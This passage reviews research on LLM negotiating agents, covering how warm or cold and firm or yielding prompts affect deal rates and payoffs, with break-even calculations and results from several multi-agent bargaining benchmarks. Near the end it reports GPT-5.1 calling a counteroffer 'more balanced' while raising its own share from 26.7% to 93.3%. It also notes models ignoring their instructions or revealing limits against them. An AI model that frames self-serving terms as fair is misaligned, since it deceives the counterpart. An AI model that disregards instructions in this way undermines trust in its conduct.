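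The carrier's earnings bear more directly on whether firmness is profitable. The carrier gets the part of the range that the broker doesn't keep, so its average is that share multiplied by the agreement rate, again counting failed negotiations as zero. Among the language models, the deadline exploiter averaged 29% of the range, the anchoring carrier 28%, tit-for-tat 22%, the hardliner 18% and the cooperative carrier 14%. Among the fixed rules, the deadline exploiter also came first, with 34%, but the hardliner came last, with 3%.

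Carriers that opened high or waited, and then moved, did better than the one that conceded steadily from the start. Refusing to move worked badly under the fixed rule. The broker's formula partly explains both results. It raises the broker's offers as the rounds pass, whatever the carrier does, which rewards waiting. The offers also normally stop at the middle of the range, so a carrier that demands 60% by round 8 will nearly always leave.

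The language-model hardliner did much better than the fixed rule because it was less firm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes ignored their instructions to walk away. A "hardliner" persona can therefore produce quite different concession paths, so readers may learn little about firmness from a study that reports only the persona's name.

#### Letting software set the price

The freight study also shows that a principal can separate words from offers in practice, since a language model can write the broker's messages while a formula sets the price. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues let a language model choose the broker's offers. It reached agreement 69.6% of the time, against 64.4% for the formula, a difference that could be due to chance. But it kept less of the price range per deal, 64% against 69%. It also made an offer worse than its previous one an average of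 2.64 times per negotiation, which a real carrier might take as bad faith.

Across all negotiations, the two brokers kept about the same share, 44% to 45%. So the formula didn't reduce the principal's share on average, and a designer using it could make the messages as friendly as they like. The researchers didn't vary the friendliness of those messages, so we can't tell from the study whether friendlier messages would close more deals.

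### How models concede when nobody sets their offers

Most principals won't use a formula, so it matters how models pace their offers on their own. *LLM Rationalis?* compares how people and four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller can't accept less than $225,000, and the buyer can't pay more than $235,000. Each model negotiated against itself 100 times in ordinary language, and the researchers also ran a version where the two sides exchanged only numbers.

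They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and used it to calculate a rigidity index:

*rigidity = 1 − (length of the fast-concession stretch / number of rounds)*

A negotiator who makes most of their concessions in a short burst scores near 1, and one who concedes steadily throughout scores near 0. Human negotiations in ordinary language lasted 5.6 rounds on average, so a person who made most of their concessions within two rounds would score about 0.64.

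| | Median price, language | Median price, numbers only | Buyer's rigidity, language | Seller's rigidity, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

Human buyers and sellers both conceded little for most of the negotiation and then moved quickly. The models did something similar as sellers, but as buyers they conceded much more evenly. The researchers interpret GPT-4.1-mini's low index score as a buyer as a sign of "over-compliance", but that buyer typically paid $225,000, the best price it could get. The index measures the timing of concessions, not their size, and a buyer that starts near the seller's minimum can raise its offers gradually without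 giving much away. The models hurt their results more as sellers, because several revealed their minimum price early, against instructions.

Listening and empathetic questions made up 30% of the tactics that the researchers identified in human negotiations, but less than 5% for every model. Human negotiators as a group therefore combined empathy with long stretches of firmness, although the averages don't show whether the same individuals did both. The averages also don't show that this combination earns negotiators more, because both sides were human and split the surplus evenly.

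Adding language changed each model's median price by at most $500, or 5% of the $10,000 surplus. This suggests that offers mattered much more than words in this case. But the researchers added ordinary conversation, not warmth in particular, and they gave it to both sides, so any advantage to the buyer could have cancelled out an advantage to the seller.

A further experiment varied each side's outside option and time pressure. When the prompts included details of the house and nearby sales, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. The same model ran every agent in the MIT competition. A designer who specifies only the model's tone may therefore get a pattern of concessions that has little to do with the principal's situation. The paper concludes that better models don't bargain better, but it tested only small models,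 and the Yale and Anthropic results suggest that they do.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies varies an agent's own tone and its offers separately in the same negotiations. An experiment that did so could use one model as every seller of the chair and let a formula set its prices and decide when to accept a bid. A firm version of the formula might open at $115 and concede slowly, while a yielding version might open at $90 and concede quickly. Software would randomly assign each negotiation one version and, independently, a warm or cold tone. The model would then write a message around each price, so warm and cold sellers with the same version would ask for the same amounts in the same rounds.

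The researchers would need several wordings of each tone, so that the result didn't depend on one phrase. They would also have to check the messages for hints that the price is flexible. A warm seller that asks for $115 but adds "I'm sure we can work something out" has weakened its offer without changing the number. The counterparts should be free to walk away and include several models, since TERMS-Bench found that models differ in how they use wording.

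The experiment would give four average payoffs, with failed negotiations included in the averages. Warmth might be worth more alongside firm offers, because a firm seller has more deals at risk, and so more to rescue. Or it might be worth less, if buyers hold out longer because they take friendliness as a sign that the price will soon fall. The MIT data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

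Results of individual negotiations in the MIT chair case had a standard deviation of about $31, so researchers would need about 2,300 negotiations to have an 80% chance of detecting a $3.60 difference between warm and cold sellers. Detecting an interaction of the same size between tone and firmness would take about 9,100, because it is a difference between two differences. That many chair negotiations would cost less than $10 at the token prices Vaccaro and colleagues list for GPT-4o-mini, though a stronger model would cost more.

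It would help to add negotiations in which the model gets the same warm or cold instruction but chooses its own prices. If the warm sellers then open lower or concede faster than the cold ones, the instruction is affecting their prices as well as their tone. A principal who wanted a friendly agent would then do better to have software, rather than the model, set the prices.

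## How the value of a failed deal changes the answer

Warm agents in the MIT competition got slightly worse terms but still earned more, because they closed more deals. How much that helps a principal depends on what the principal gets when a deal falls through. Vaccaro and colleagues set this payoff at 500 points in the two contract cases, where one side could earn at most 3,500. In real negotiations it varies a lot. A manufacturer loses little from an impasse if it can call three other suppliers the same afternoon, but a great deal if its production line stops without the part.

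### The break-even point

Write *p* for an agent's deal rate, *v* for its average payoff from a deal and *d* for its payoff at an impasse. The accounting identity for expected payoff becomes

*pv + (1 − p)d = d + p(v − d)*

In other words, the principal can count on *d*, and each deal adds *v* − *d*. Using *h* for a hard-line agent (here, one with a cold prompt) and *w* for a warm one, the hard-line agent earns more when

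*p_h(v_h − d) > p_w(v_w − d)*

If the warm agent closes more deals, rearranging this gives the impasse payoff above which the hard-line agent wins:

*d > (p_w v_w − p_h v_h) / (p_w − p_h)*

The published equations for the MIT rental case are enough to work out how the value of a failed deal changes the comparison between two agents that both score 50 for dominance, one with a warmth of 20 and the other with a warmth of 80.

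1. Among completed deals, the predicted payoff is 2,840.97 − 1.79 × warmth + 0.20 × dominance. That gives the cold agent 2,815 points per deal and the warm agent 2,708.
2. Over all negotiations, the predicted payoff is 1,652.48 + 4.52 × warmth − 0.33 × dominance. That gives the cold agent 1,726 points and the warm agent 1,998.
3. An impasse paid 500, so the deal rate is (overall payoff − 500) / (payoff per deal − 500). For the cold agent this is 1,226 / 2,315, or 53%. For the warm agent it is 1,498 / 2,208, or 68%.
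4. Putting these into the last formula gives a break-even impasse payoff of about 2,325 points.

In 100 negotiations, the cold agent closes about 53 deals and gets 107 points more from each than the warm agent would, for a total gain of about 5,700 points. But it also misses about 15 deals that the warm agent would have closed, and loses 2,708 − *d* points on each, where *d* is the value of an impasse. The gain covers these losses only if the agent loses no more than about 383 points per missed deal, so an impasse must be worth at least 2,325 points.

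The break-even impasse payoff is 86% of what the warm agent gets from a deal, and more than four times what an impasse was actually worth. The warm agent's lead shrinks by about 15 points for every 100 points added to the impasse payoff, from 271 points when an impasse is worth 500 to about 123 when it is worth 1,500. Varying the estimated points lost to warmth within deals by two standard errors either way gives a break-even point between roughly 2,200 and 2,450.

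The same calculation works for the employment contract and the sale of the used table.

| Case | Cold agent's payoff per deal | Warm agent's payoff per deal | Actual impasse payoff | Break-even impasse payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | 2,815 | 2,708 | 500 | 2,325 |
| Employment | 2,153 | 2,113 | 500 | 1,865 |
| Used table | $56 | $49 | $0 | $31 |

In the table case, payoffs are measured from the outside option, so a cold agent would break even if its outside option were $31 better and nothing else changed. That is only 64% of the warm agent's payoff per deal, because warmth reduced payoffs within deals much more there than in the contract cases. In the chair case, that reduction is too uncertain to give a useful break-even point.

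#### Would agents behave the same way?

All these calculations assume that agents who knew an impasse paid 500 would make the same offers and close the same deals if it paid 2,325. A sensible agent would instead turn down deals that paid less than an impasse. If the payoffs from rental deals roughly follow a bell curve, about 15% of the warm agent's deals paid less than 2,325. The cold agent would have fewer bad deals to refuse, so this change alone would help the warm agent more and raise the break-even point slightly.

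The assumption of fixed behaviour may be less unrealistic than it sounds. *LLM Rationalis?* found that GPT-4o-mini, the model that ran every MIT agent, settled at the same median price however strong the seller's position was.

The counterpart's outside option matters too. Jared Curhan suggests that people with poor outside options put up with bad treatment. If so, a cold agent would lose fewer deals against a desperate counterpart. A principal with a poor outside option has more to gain from warmth, but perhaps not if the other side is equally desperate.

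### When nearly every deal closes

When few deals fail, warmth has little to rescue, but its cost within deals remains. To come out ahead, the warm agent needs

*p_w / p_h > (v_h − d) / (v_w − d)*

In the rental case the right-hand side is 2,315 / 2,208, or about 1.05, so the warm agent has to close about 5% more deals than the cold one. If the cold agent closes more than about 95% of its negotiations, the warm agent would need a deal rate above 100%. This limit is about 98% in the employment case and 87% for the used table.

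Suppose a cold rental agent closes 97% of its negotiations and a warm one closes 99%, with the MIT payoffs otherwise unchanged. The cold agent now averages 2,746 points per negotiation and the warm one 2,686. The warm agent still closes more deals, but it earns its principal 60 fewer points per negotiation on average.

Average deal rates in the four MIT cases ranged from 63% to 75%. Rates were much higher in several 2026 tests. In the Yale tournament, most models closed more than 90% of the negotiations in which a profitable deal was possible. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts, and 98.9% of the negotiations in their main experiment ended in agreement. The three strongest models reached agreement every time.

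If deal rates like these are normal for newer models, the main reason for making an agent warm mostly no longer applies. This is a tentative inference, though, because nobody has rerun the MIT competition with frontier models.

The deal rate depends on the setting as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the MIT competition, was also one of the nine that Liang and Xu tested. Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations in their main experiment failed, and GPT-4o-mini took part in 240. Even if all the failures were among those 240, it closed at least 90% of them, a far higher rate than in the MIT final. Liang and Xu gave agents a common set of plain instructions and made an impasse worth nothing, while the MIT agents had instructions from hundreds of people, some of whom wanted their agent to bully the other side.

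We therefore can't infer much from the 98.9% figure about how often a frontier model with a hostile prompt would close a deal. The 2026 evidence on deal rates by style is thin and mixed. The angry buyers that Luca, Singh and Lepri tested closed almost no deals, so style can still sharply lower the deal rate. But the competitive persona in the 2025 study by Jeon and colleagues combined a very high deal rate with the best earnings, as the ceiling argument predicts, although that persona changed offers as well as tone.

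#### Agreements that should have failed

A high deal rate can also include agreements that were worse than no deal. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in which agents shop online, order food, hail rides and rent apartments. The agents negotiate price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length, sometimes in markets with several buyers or sellers. Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. The benchmark's prompts can specify a personality, but the paper reports no results by negotiating style.

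Liu and colleagues conclude that models reach agreements easily but have trouble reaching good ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, and its agreed contracts captured 67% of the largest possible joint surplus on average. But when the researchers averaged over all tasks, counting failures and contracts that left either side worse off as zero, the figure fell to 54%. Timeouts explain less than one percentage point of that drop, so many of its contracts probably left at least one side worse off than walking away. For InternVL3-38B, an open model, the figure fell from 57% to 29%.

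Weak models had the same problem in the supply-contract study. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side 36% of the time, although it was instructed to reject such offers. None of the three strongest models' negotiations ended this way. A principal with a weak model shouldn't want it to close every deal, and a warm prompt that makes it more eager to agree could do harm.

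AgenticPay's scoring rules also show how much a benchmark's designer can influence the result in advance. A valid deal in the first round earns an agent 20 points, even if the contract is worth nothing to it, plus up to 80 for its share of the surplus. A failed negotiation scores about −2.6. Avoiding an impasse is therefore worth as much as capturing an extra 28% of the maximum joint surplus. These rules would favour whichever agents closed more deals, friendly or tough, but a principal with a good outside option might need the opposite ranking.

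### A rejected offer is not a failed deal

People sometimes argue against hard bargaining on the grounds that the other side will reject aggressive offers. It often will, but *p* in the break-even condition is the share of *negotiations* that end in a deal, and an agent can usually make more than one offer. If the counterpart accepts each offer with probability *q* and stays for *n* offers, the deal rate is

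*p = 1 − (1 − q)^n*

An agent whose counterpart rejects 70% of its offers still closes 83% of its negotiations if it can make up to five offers in each, assuming the chance of acceptance stays the same each time and the counterpart doesn't end the talks early.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and purpose-built "Bayesian" agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. Each player proposes three trades, such as four green chips for five red ones, and the others can accept or decline. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then repeated it from the same starting positions with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian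 agents.

A Bayesian agent keeps a list of what the other players' values might be, with a probability for each. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, accounting for the chance that somebody accepts. If everyone declines, it crosses off every set of values under which another player should have accepted, which helps it make a better proposal next time.

These results are for the three-colour version. The first column gives each group's total gain as a share of the largest possible total.

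| Players | Share of possible gain | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |

The Bayesian agents' groups earned the most, even though the other players often rejected the agents' proposals. GPT-4o made generous proposals that other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted, but its groups did only about as well as people. Qian and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often gave chips away early and couldn't take a better trade later, a loss that the deal rate doesn't measure.

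This is good evidence that an agent can get many rejections and still do well, but weaker evidence for hard bargaining. Every group contained only one type of player, so no Bayesian agent ever faced a language model or a person. The total gain also doesn't depend on how aggressively a proposer splits it, so the Bayesian groups must have done better by finding larger or better-matched trades. And although Bayesian agents ask for a lot when proposing, they are extremely accommodating when responding. They accept any offer that leaves them even slightly better off, unlike an angry buyer who turns down a good price.

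The rules also prevented players from insulting each other or walking out, so a rejected proposal used up only one of the group's nine turns. In the MIT competition, a counterpart could leave for good, but a high opening offer still didn't necessarily end the talks, as Therapist 2.0 showed. The same was true of o3 in the Yale tournament.

### The cost of taking longer

Holding out may delay a deal even when it doesn't prevent one. Liang and Xu measured this by telling both sides how quickly a contract lost value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of $100 in the first round is worth $90 in the second and $81 in the third. The buyer and seller had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

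The researchers calculated that fully rational players would agree after an average of 1.25 rounds, but the models took 2.98. Ignoring delay, the models captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, and failed deals accounted for only 1.1 percentage points of the shortfall. Once the researchers discounted for time, the models captured just 66.2%, so delay reduced the surplus far more than failed deals did in this experiment.

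Those discount factors are severe, ranging from 0.9 down to 0.4 per round, and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. Language models can exchange offers in seconds, so for most principals an extra round would barely reduce the value of a deal, unless a manager has to approve each offer or the goods are perishable.

Holding out can also earn a seller more than the delay costs. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it earned an average of $931 in 2.46 rounds. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680 in 2.03 rounds. Every negotiation ended in a deal. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 0.43 rounds would reduce the value of the profit by about 4%, while GPT-5.2's profit was 37% higher. The comparison swaps the models on both sides, so it can't show how much of the gain came from patience rather than general ability.

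The stated cost of delay strongly affected how buyers and sellers split the surplus. Buyers got about 71% when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but only 40% when the numbers were reversed. A principal can exploit this by telling the agent that delay costs less than it does. When sellers' true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if their prompt gave it as 0.9. But both agents saw the stated figure, so the buyer may have conceded because the seller appeared able to wait. In a real negotiation, the seller's agent would have to convince the buyer that the seller could wait.

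## How the answer depends on the other side's style

A tournament average describes how an agent did against one particular set of opponents. In the MIT competition, some entrants wrote agents to bully the other side and some wrote agents to please it. The same style could produce quite different results for a firm whose agent meets only tough purchasing software, or only polite assistants.

### Who gains from a warm agent

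Vaccaro and colleagues also fitted their equation with the counterpart's warmth and dominance scores added. The estimates for an agent's own style hardly changed, and the new terms show how much each side gains from an extra point of warmth. "Ns" marks an estimate not distinguishable from zero.

| Case | Own warmth, all negotiations | Counterpart's warmth, all negotiations | Own warmth, given a deal | Counterpart's warmth, given a deal |
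|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$0.12 | +$0.27 | −$0.12 | +$0.12 |
| Chair | +$0.06 | +$0.09 | −$0.02 (ns) | +$0.03 |
| Employment | +2.24 | +2.97 | −0.65 | +0.82 |
| Rental | +4.55 | +6.50 | −1.75 | +1.68 |

In the rental case, each additional point of warmth raises the score of the agent's own principal by 4.55 points and the other side's by 6.50. The principal therefore gets about 41% of the joint gain, compared with about 31% in the table case. The other side gains more in all four cases, although the differences in the chair and employment cases are small enough to be due to chance.

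Both sides benefit when warmth prevents an impasse. But in completed rental deals, the warm agent loses 1.75 points and its counterpart gains 1.68, which is close to a pure transfer.

For two rental agents that both score 50 for dominance, the equation simplifies to

*points = 1,231.3 + 4.55 × own warmth + 6.50 × counterpart's warmth*

If a cold agent scores 20 for warmth and a warm one 80, the predicted payoffs to the agent in each row are:

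| | Cold counterpart | Warm counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cold agent | 1,452 | 1,842 |
| Warm agent | 1,725 | 2,115 |

The deal rates follow from these figures, the equation for completed deals and the 500 points for an impasse. Two cold agents reach a deal about 42% of the time, a mixed pair 57% and two warm agents 72%.

When a cold agent negotiates with a warm one, the cold agent outscores it by 1,842 points to 1,725, but the cold agent's principal would have earned 273 points more by using a warm agent. Scoring agents by who got more in each negotiation would therefore wrongly favor coldness. Tit for tat likewise won Axelrod's tournament without ever outscoring the player it faced.

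The result would be different in a market where every pair reached a deal. Under the equation for completed deals alone, two cold agents would earn 2,746 points each and two warm ones 2,741, so the group would earn about the same whichever style everyone used. But each principal could gain 105 points, at the other side's expense, by switching from a warm agent to a cold one.

### What the equation can't show

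In the table above, the warm agent earns exactly 273 points more than the cold one against either type of counterpart. This result is partly an assumption, because the equation adds the effects of the two agents' styles and has no term for how they combine, so it gives warmth the same value against everyone.

Suppose the true payoffs were these instead:

| | Cold counterpart | Warm counterpart |
|---|---|---|
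| Cold agent | 1,302 | 1,992 |
| Warm agent | 1,875 | 1,965 |

Here a cold agent does slightly better than a warm one against a warm counterpart, and much worse against a cold one. If half the agents were warm and half cold, the equation would give the same estimates for both tables, so it can't be used to detect a game in which being cold helps only against warm counterparts.

A cold agent could plausibly take better terms from warm counterparts and lose few deals, because they may be slow to walk out. In the Yale tournament, o3 as seller took much more of the surplus from a weak buyer than from a copy of itself, but those buyers were different models, not the same model with different instructions.

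Vaccaro and colleagues left the counterpart's style out of their main equation because every agent met every other, so an agent's own style was almost unrelated to its opponents'. That is a good reason to trust the average effect of warmth among these agents, but the effect could differ in another set of agents or from one kind of opponent to another.

Testing whether the effect of an agent's warmth depends on its counterpart's warmth would require no new negotiations. It would only require adding the product of the two to the statistical model. Vaccaro and colleagues committed to releasing all the transcripts, prompts and outcomes once a journal accepted their paper.

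### How entrants changed their agents

The entrants' agents were colder and more dominant in the second MIT round than in the first. This is surprising, because warm agents had earned more in the first round, which was the table sale.

Besides competitive pressure, one possible reason is that a bad price is easier to notice than a missed deal. In completed table sales, each point of warmth cost an agent 12 cents, so a designer who studied only those deals would have wrongly concluded that warmth hurts an agent's overall results. Many entrants had also expected from the start that ruthlessness would win.

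No comparison group revised its prompts without seeing results. The final also offered prizes and included contracts covering several issues, so the feedback may not have caused the change.

If the same thing happened in a real market, much of the loss would fall on other people. When a designer cuts a rental agent's warmth by 10 points, the designer's own principal loses about 46 points per negotiation and the other side loses 65. If every designer did this, each principal would lose about 110.

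Dominance in the chair case resembles an arms race, in that each principal can sensibly want a more dominant agent even though they gain almost nothing when everyone has one. Each point of dominance adds about 6 cents to an agent's earnings and takes about 5 cents from its counterpart's. A principal who raises an agent's dominance by 60 points gains about $3.60, but if the other side does the same, each gains only about 60 cents, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

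### One greedy party among six

The MIT negotiations had only two sides. With more parties, researchers can add tough agents to an otherwise accommodating group and see how many it takes before the group fails to agree.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. The parties include the company proposing the project, a funder and an environmental group. They have to settle five issues, which allow 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option, up to a total of 100, and a minimum total it needs from any deal. After 24 turns, the proposer names a final deal, which passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. Only 55 of the 720 deals pass.

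The researchers told "compromising" agents to seek a balanced deal and accommodate the others, and "greedy" agents to get as much as possible for themselves while still aiming for an agreement. These instructions concern what an agent demands, so the greedy agents are hard-line in their offers but not necessarily in tone.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other models in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*. The table shows how often the final deal passed. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study.

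| Players | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Environmental group greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Proposer greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two of the proposer's allies greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |

Figures are safer to compare within a column than across columns, partly because Carrasco Pollo and colleagues fixed an error in the original scoring code that could inflate the success rate.

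With GPT-4 and Qwen, groups often still agreed when one or two ordinary parties were greedy, but rarely when everyone was. A greedy proposer reduced agreement much more than a greedy environmental group did, probably because the proposer has a veto and proposes the final deal.

Abdelnabi and colleagues found that greed could still benefit the party that tried it, because the final deal sometimes over-rewarded the greedy agent and left the others with less. If talks failed, each party got its minimum, so the break-even calculation for impasses applies here too. With GPT-4, a greedy environmental group cut the success rate from 81% to 57%. To come out ahead, it would have to raise its average gain over its minimum by more than 42% in the deals that passed, and a greedy proposer would have to triple its gain.

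#### When greed raised agreement

With the two newer models, making the environmental group greedy raised the success rate. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have conceded earlier or formed broader coalitions in response.

Each figure in the reproduction comes from only 20 games. Qwen's increase from 17 successes to 19 means very little, and GPT-4o-mini's increase from 11 to 16 could also be chance.

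The result for GPT-4o-mini with two greedy parties, 19 successes out of 20, is harder to dismiss. The researchers also tried 16 prompt versions for all-compromising groups of this model, and none succeeded more than 65% of the time. But adding an agent instructed to sabotage the talks also raised agreement, to 90%. Perhaps weak models reach deals more easily when at least one party has a definite position, whatever it is, but nobody has tested this.

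A game can also succeed without satisfying every party. With Qwen and a greedy environmental group, 95% of final deals passed, but none met all six parties' minimums. The greedy agent scored higher than it did when compromising, so it probably wasn't the party that usually fell short of its minimum.

### Agents that know how far they can push

How hard an agent bargains can also depend on what it knows about the other side. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including some of the strongest available in late 2026. They told every agent to maximise its own gains and varied only how much it knew about its counterpart.

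In one game, two agents traded goods. Each could see the other's goods but not how much the other valued them. In one condition, the researchers told each agent which good its counterpart preferred. In another, they gave it the counterpart's exact values.

Suppose agent A has some of good X and wants some of good Y, which agent B has. A values each X at $2 and each Y at $5, while B values each X at $6 and each Y at $1. They are considering a swap of two X for two Y when A proposes to give only one X for the two Y.

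| Trade | A gains | B gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two X for two Y | $6 | $10 | $16 |
| One X for two Y | $8 | $4 | $12 |

Erdogan and colleagues call A's proposal an *extractive* counteroffer because it raises A's gain but lowers B's gain and the total. A can't tell whether B would still benefit from the second trade if it knows only that B prefers X, but if it knows B's exact values, it can see that B would gain $4 and may well accept.

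In markets where the second agent had more room to do this, exact values raised the number of extractive counteroffers per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But exact values could also help agents find better trades, so the effect on total gains varied between models. This table shows total gains across all markets as a share of the maximum.

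| Model | Knows the counterpart's preference | Knows its exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

When given exact values, the two models that had already found nearly all the available gains did worse, while the two that had missed many of them did better. The more capable models had few gains left to find, so they mainly used the extra information to claim a larger share. In a harder version with ten goods, where there was more to find, exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

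One principal can benefit even when total gains fall. In the markets where the second agent had more room to extract, exact values raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points with GPT-6 Sol and cut the first agent's by 22.5, so the second agent's principal gained about 50 cents for every dollar the other side lost.

#### Counterparts that can answer back

A hard line earns the most against a counterpart that must accept the offer or get nothing. In a price negotiation with one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers that knew the buyer's exact limit and made the offer took 97.3% of the surplus in completed deals. When the buyer made the offer, GPT-5.1 sellers accepted deals that left them only 0.4%.

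With six messages instead of two, the sellers' shares moved to 74.5% and 32.6%. The chance to make a counteroffer protected the weaker side, but not with every model. Sellers using xAI's Grok 4.7 still took 98.7% when they went first.

A counterpart can also protect itself by objecting. In one trade, GPT-5.1 described its counteroffer as "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent pointed this out, and they settled on a more even deal. If it had trusted the friendly wording and accepted, it would have lost most of the gains.

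#### When both sides push

Erdogan and colleagues also ran an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submitted one price without seeing the others'. Software paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price.

Here some of the strongest models did much worse with exact information. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the maximum gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. With Grok 4.7, the share dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%. The software still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the sellers asked for more and the buyers offered less, so many pairs that could have profited from trading didn't trade.

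The used chair, with its outside options of $40 and $120, shows why. Suppose a soft seller asks $50 and a tough one $100, while a soft buyer bids $110 and a tough one $60. Under the auction's rules, they gain:

| | Soft buyer | Tough buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Soft seller | Seller $40, buyer $40 | Seller $15, buyer $65 |
| Tough seller | Seller $65, buyer $15 | No trade |

In this kind of game, which game theorists call *chicken*, it is better to be tough against a soft opponent and soft against a tough one. If a fraction *q* of buyers are tough, a soft seller averages 40 − 25*q* dollars and a tough seller averages 65 − 65*q*, so the tough seller earns more when fewer than 62.5% of buyers are tough.

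In an ordinary negotiation, two tough agents can still save the deal by making concessions. The auction doesn't allow this, so they would probably do better in conversation than they do in the auction.

Most of these tests paired each model with itself, but Erdogan and colleagues also ran all six pairings of four models. In the auctions, exact information reduced total gains for every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In the trading game, the effect depended on the pairing. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points when one side had more room to extract, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained 10.8 to 23.8 points.

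The results show that capable models press harder when they can see how much the other side can give up. Because none of these agents had instructions to be tough or gentle, the results don't show how an agent with a hard-line prompt would do against one with a warm prompt.

### Testing every style against every other

A principal who knows what kind of opponents to expect needs a table of payoffs for every pairing of styles. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a way to build one. Researchers would treat warmth and dominance as coordinates and create agents at chosen points, instead of relying on the styles entrants happen to submit.

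Three levels of warmth and three of dominance would give nine styles. Letting each style play both roles against all nine, including itself, would give 81 combinations. If results varied as much as in the MIT chair case, about 960 negotiations per combination would give each average a standard error of $1. The total, roughly 78,000 negotiations, is less than half the number in the MIT competition. At the prices and message lengths that Vaccaro and colleagues report, running them all would cost about $70 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,000 with the larger GPT-4o.

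The table would show which style does best against a given opponent, but not which opponents an agent will face after other principals have reacted. To find that out, researchers could run a tournament over many rounds, in which any style that earned more than average would make up a larger share of the next round's agents.

If the payoffs resembled the fitted table for the MIT rental case, cold agents would gradually disappear and average earnings would rise towards 2,115 points. If they resembled the chair auction, tough agents would spread until they made up 62.5% of the population. Both styles would then earn about $24 per negotiation, compared with $40 if all agents had stayed soft. Researchers should start some tournaments with mostly warm agents and others with mostly cold ones, in case the outcome depends on which style is common at the start.

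A second version in which people revise the prompts after each round, as they did at MIT, would also be useful. If their agents became harsher than agents that spread only because they earned more, designers' beliefs about what works, rather than the payoffs, would be pushing the market towards tougher agents.

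## What these tests can and cannot show about more capable systems

Most of the agents in these tests run on older models that newer ones have surpassed, and they negotiate with each other only once, over imaginary goods. Each of these conditions could favour an accommodating or a hard-line style, and they don't always favour the same one.

### The buyer who paid too much

Therapist 2.0's buyer in the MIT competition agreed to pay $126 for a chair and a cushion, although it could get a similar chair for $120. In the transcript that Vaccaro and colleagues print, the buyer mentions the $120 chair in its first message, then says its budget is tight, offers $125 unprompted and repeats that offer twice.

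The buyer should have paid no more than $120, but it treated that limit as a starting point for haggling. The buyer facing The Art of the Deal also offered $125 at one point. Against a buyer who never goes above $120, a seller who insists on $126 loses the sale and gains nothing instead of $86. Such mistakes make high demands look more profitable than they would be against a careful opponent.

Another kind of mistake, walking away from a profitable deal, makes warmth look better. The chair sale always left $80 to share, yet about a third of those negotiations failed. Some failures are hard to avoid when neither side knows the other's limit, but a buyer loses $30 by walking away from a rude seller who would have taken $90. Warm agents did better because fewer of their negotiations failed, so they would gain less against counterparts that ignored rudeness and considered only the price.

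Newer models make the first mistake much less often, at least when they reason before answering. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties voted on package deals. Each party had a minimum score equal to its outside option, and a deal needed four votes to pass.

| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
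|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |

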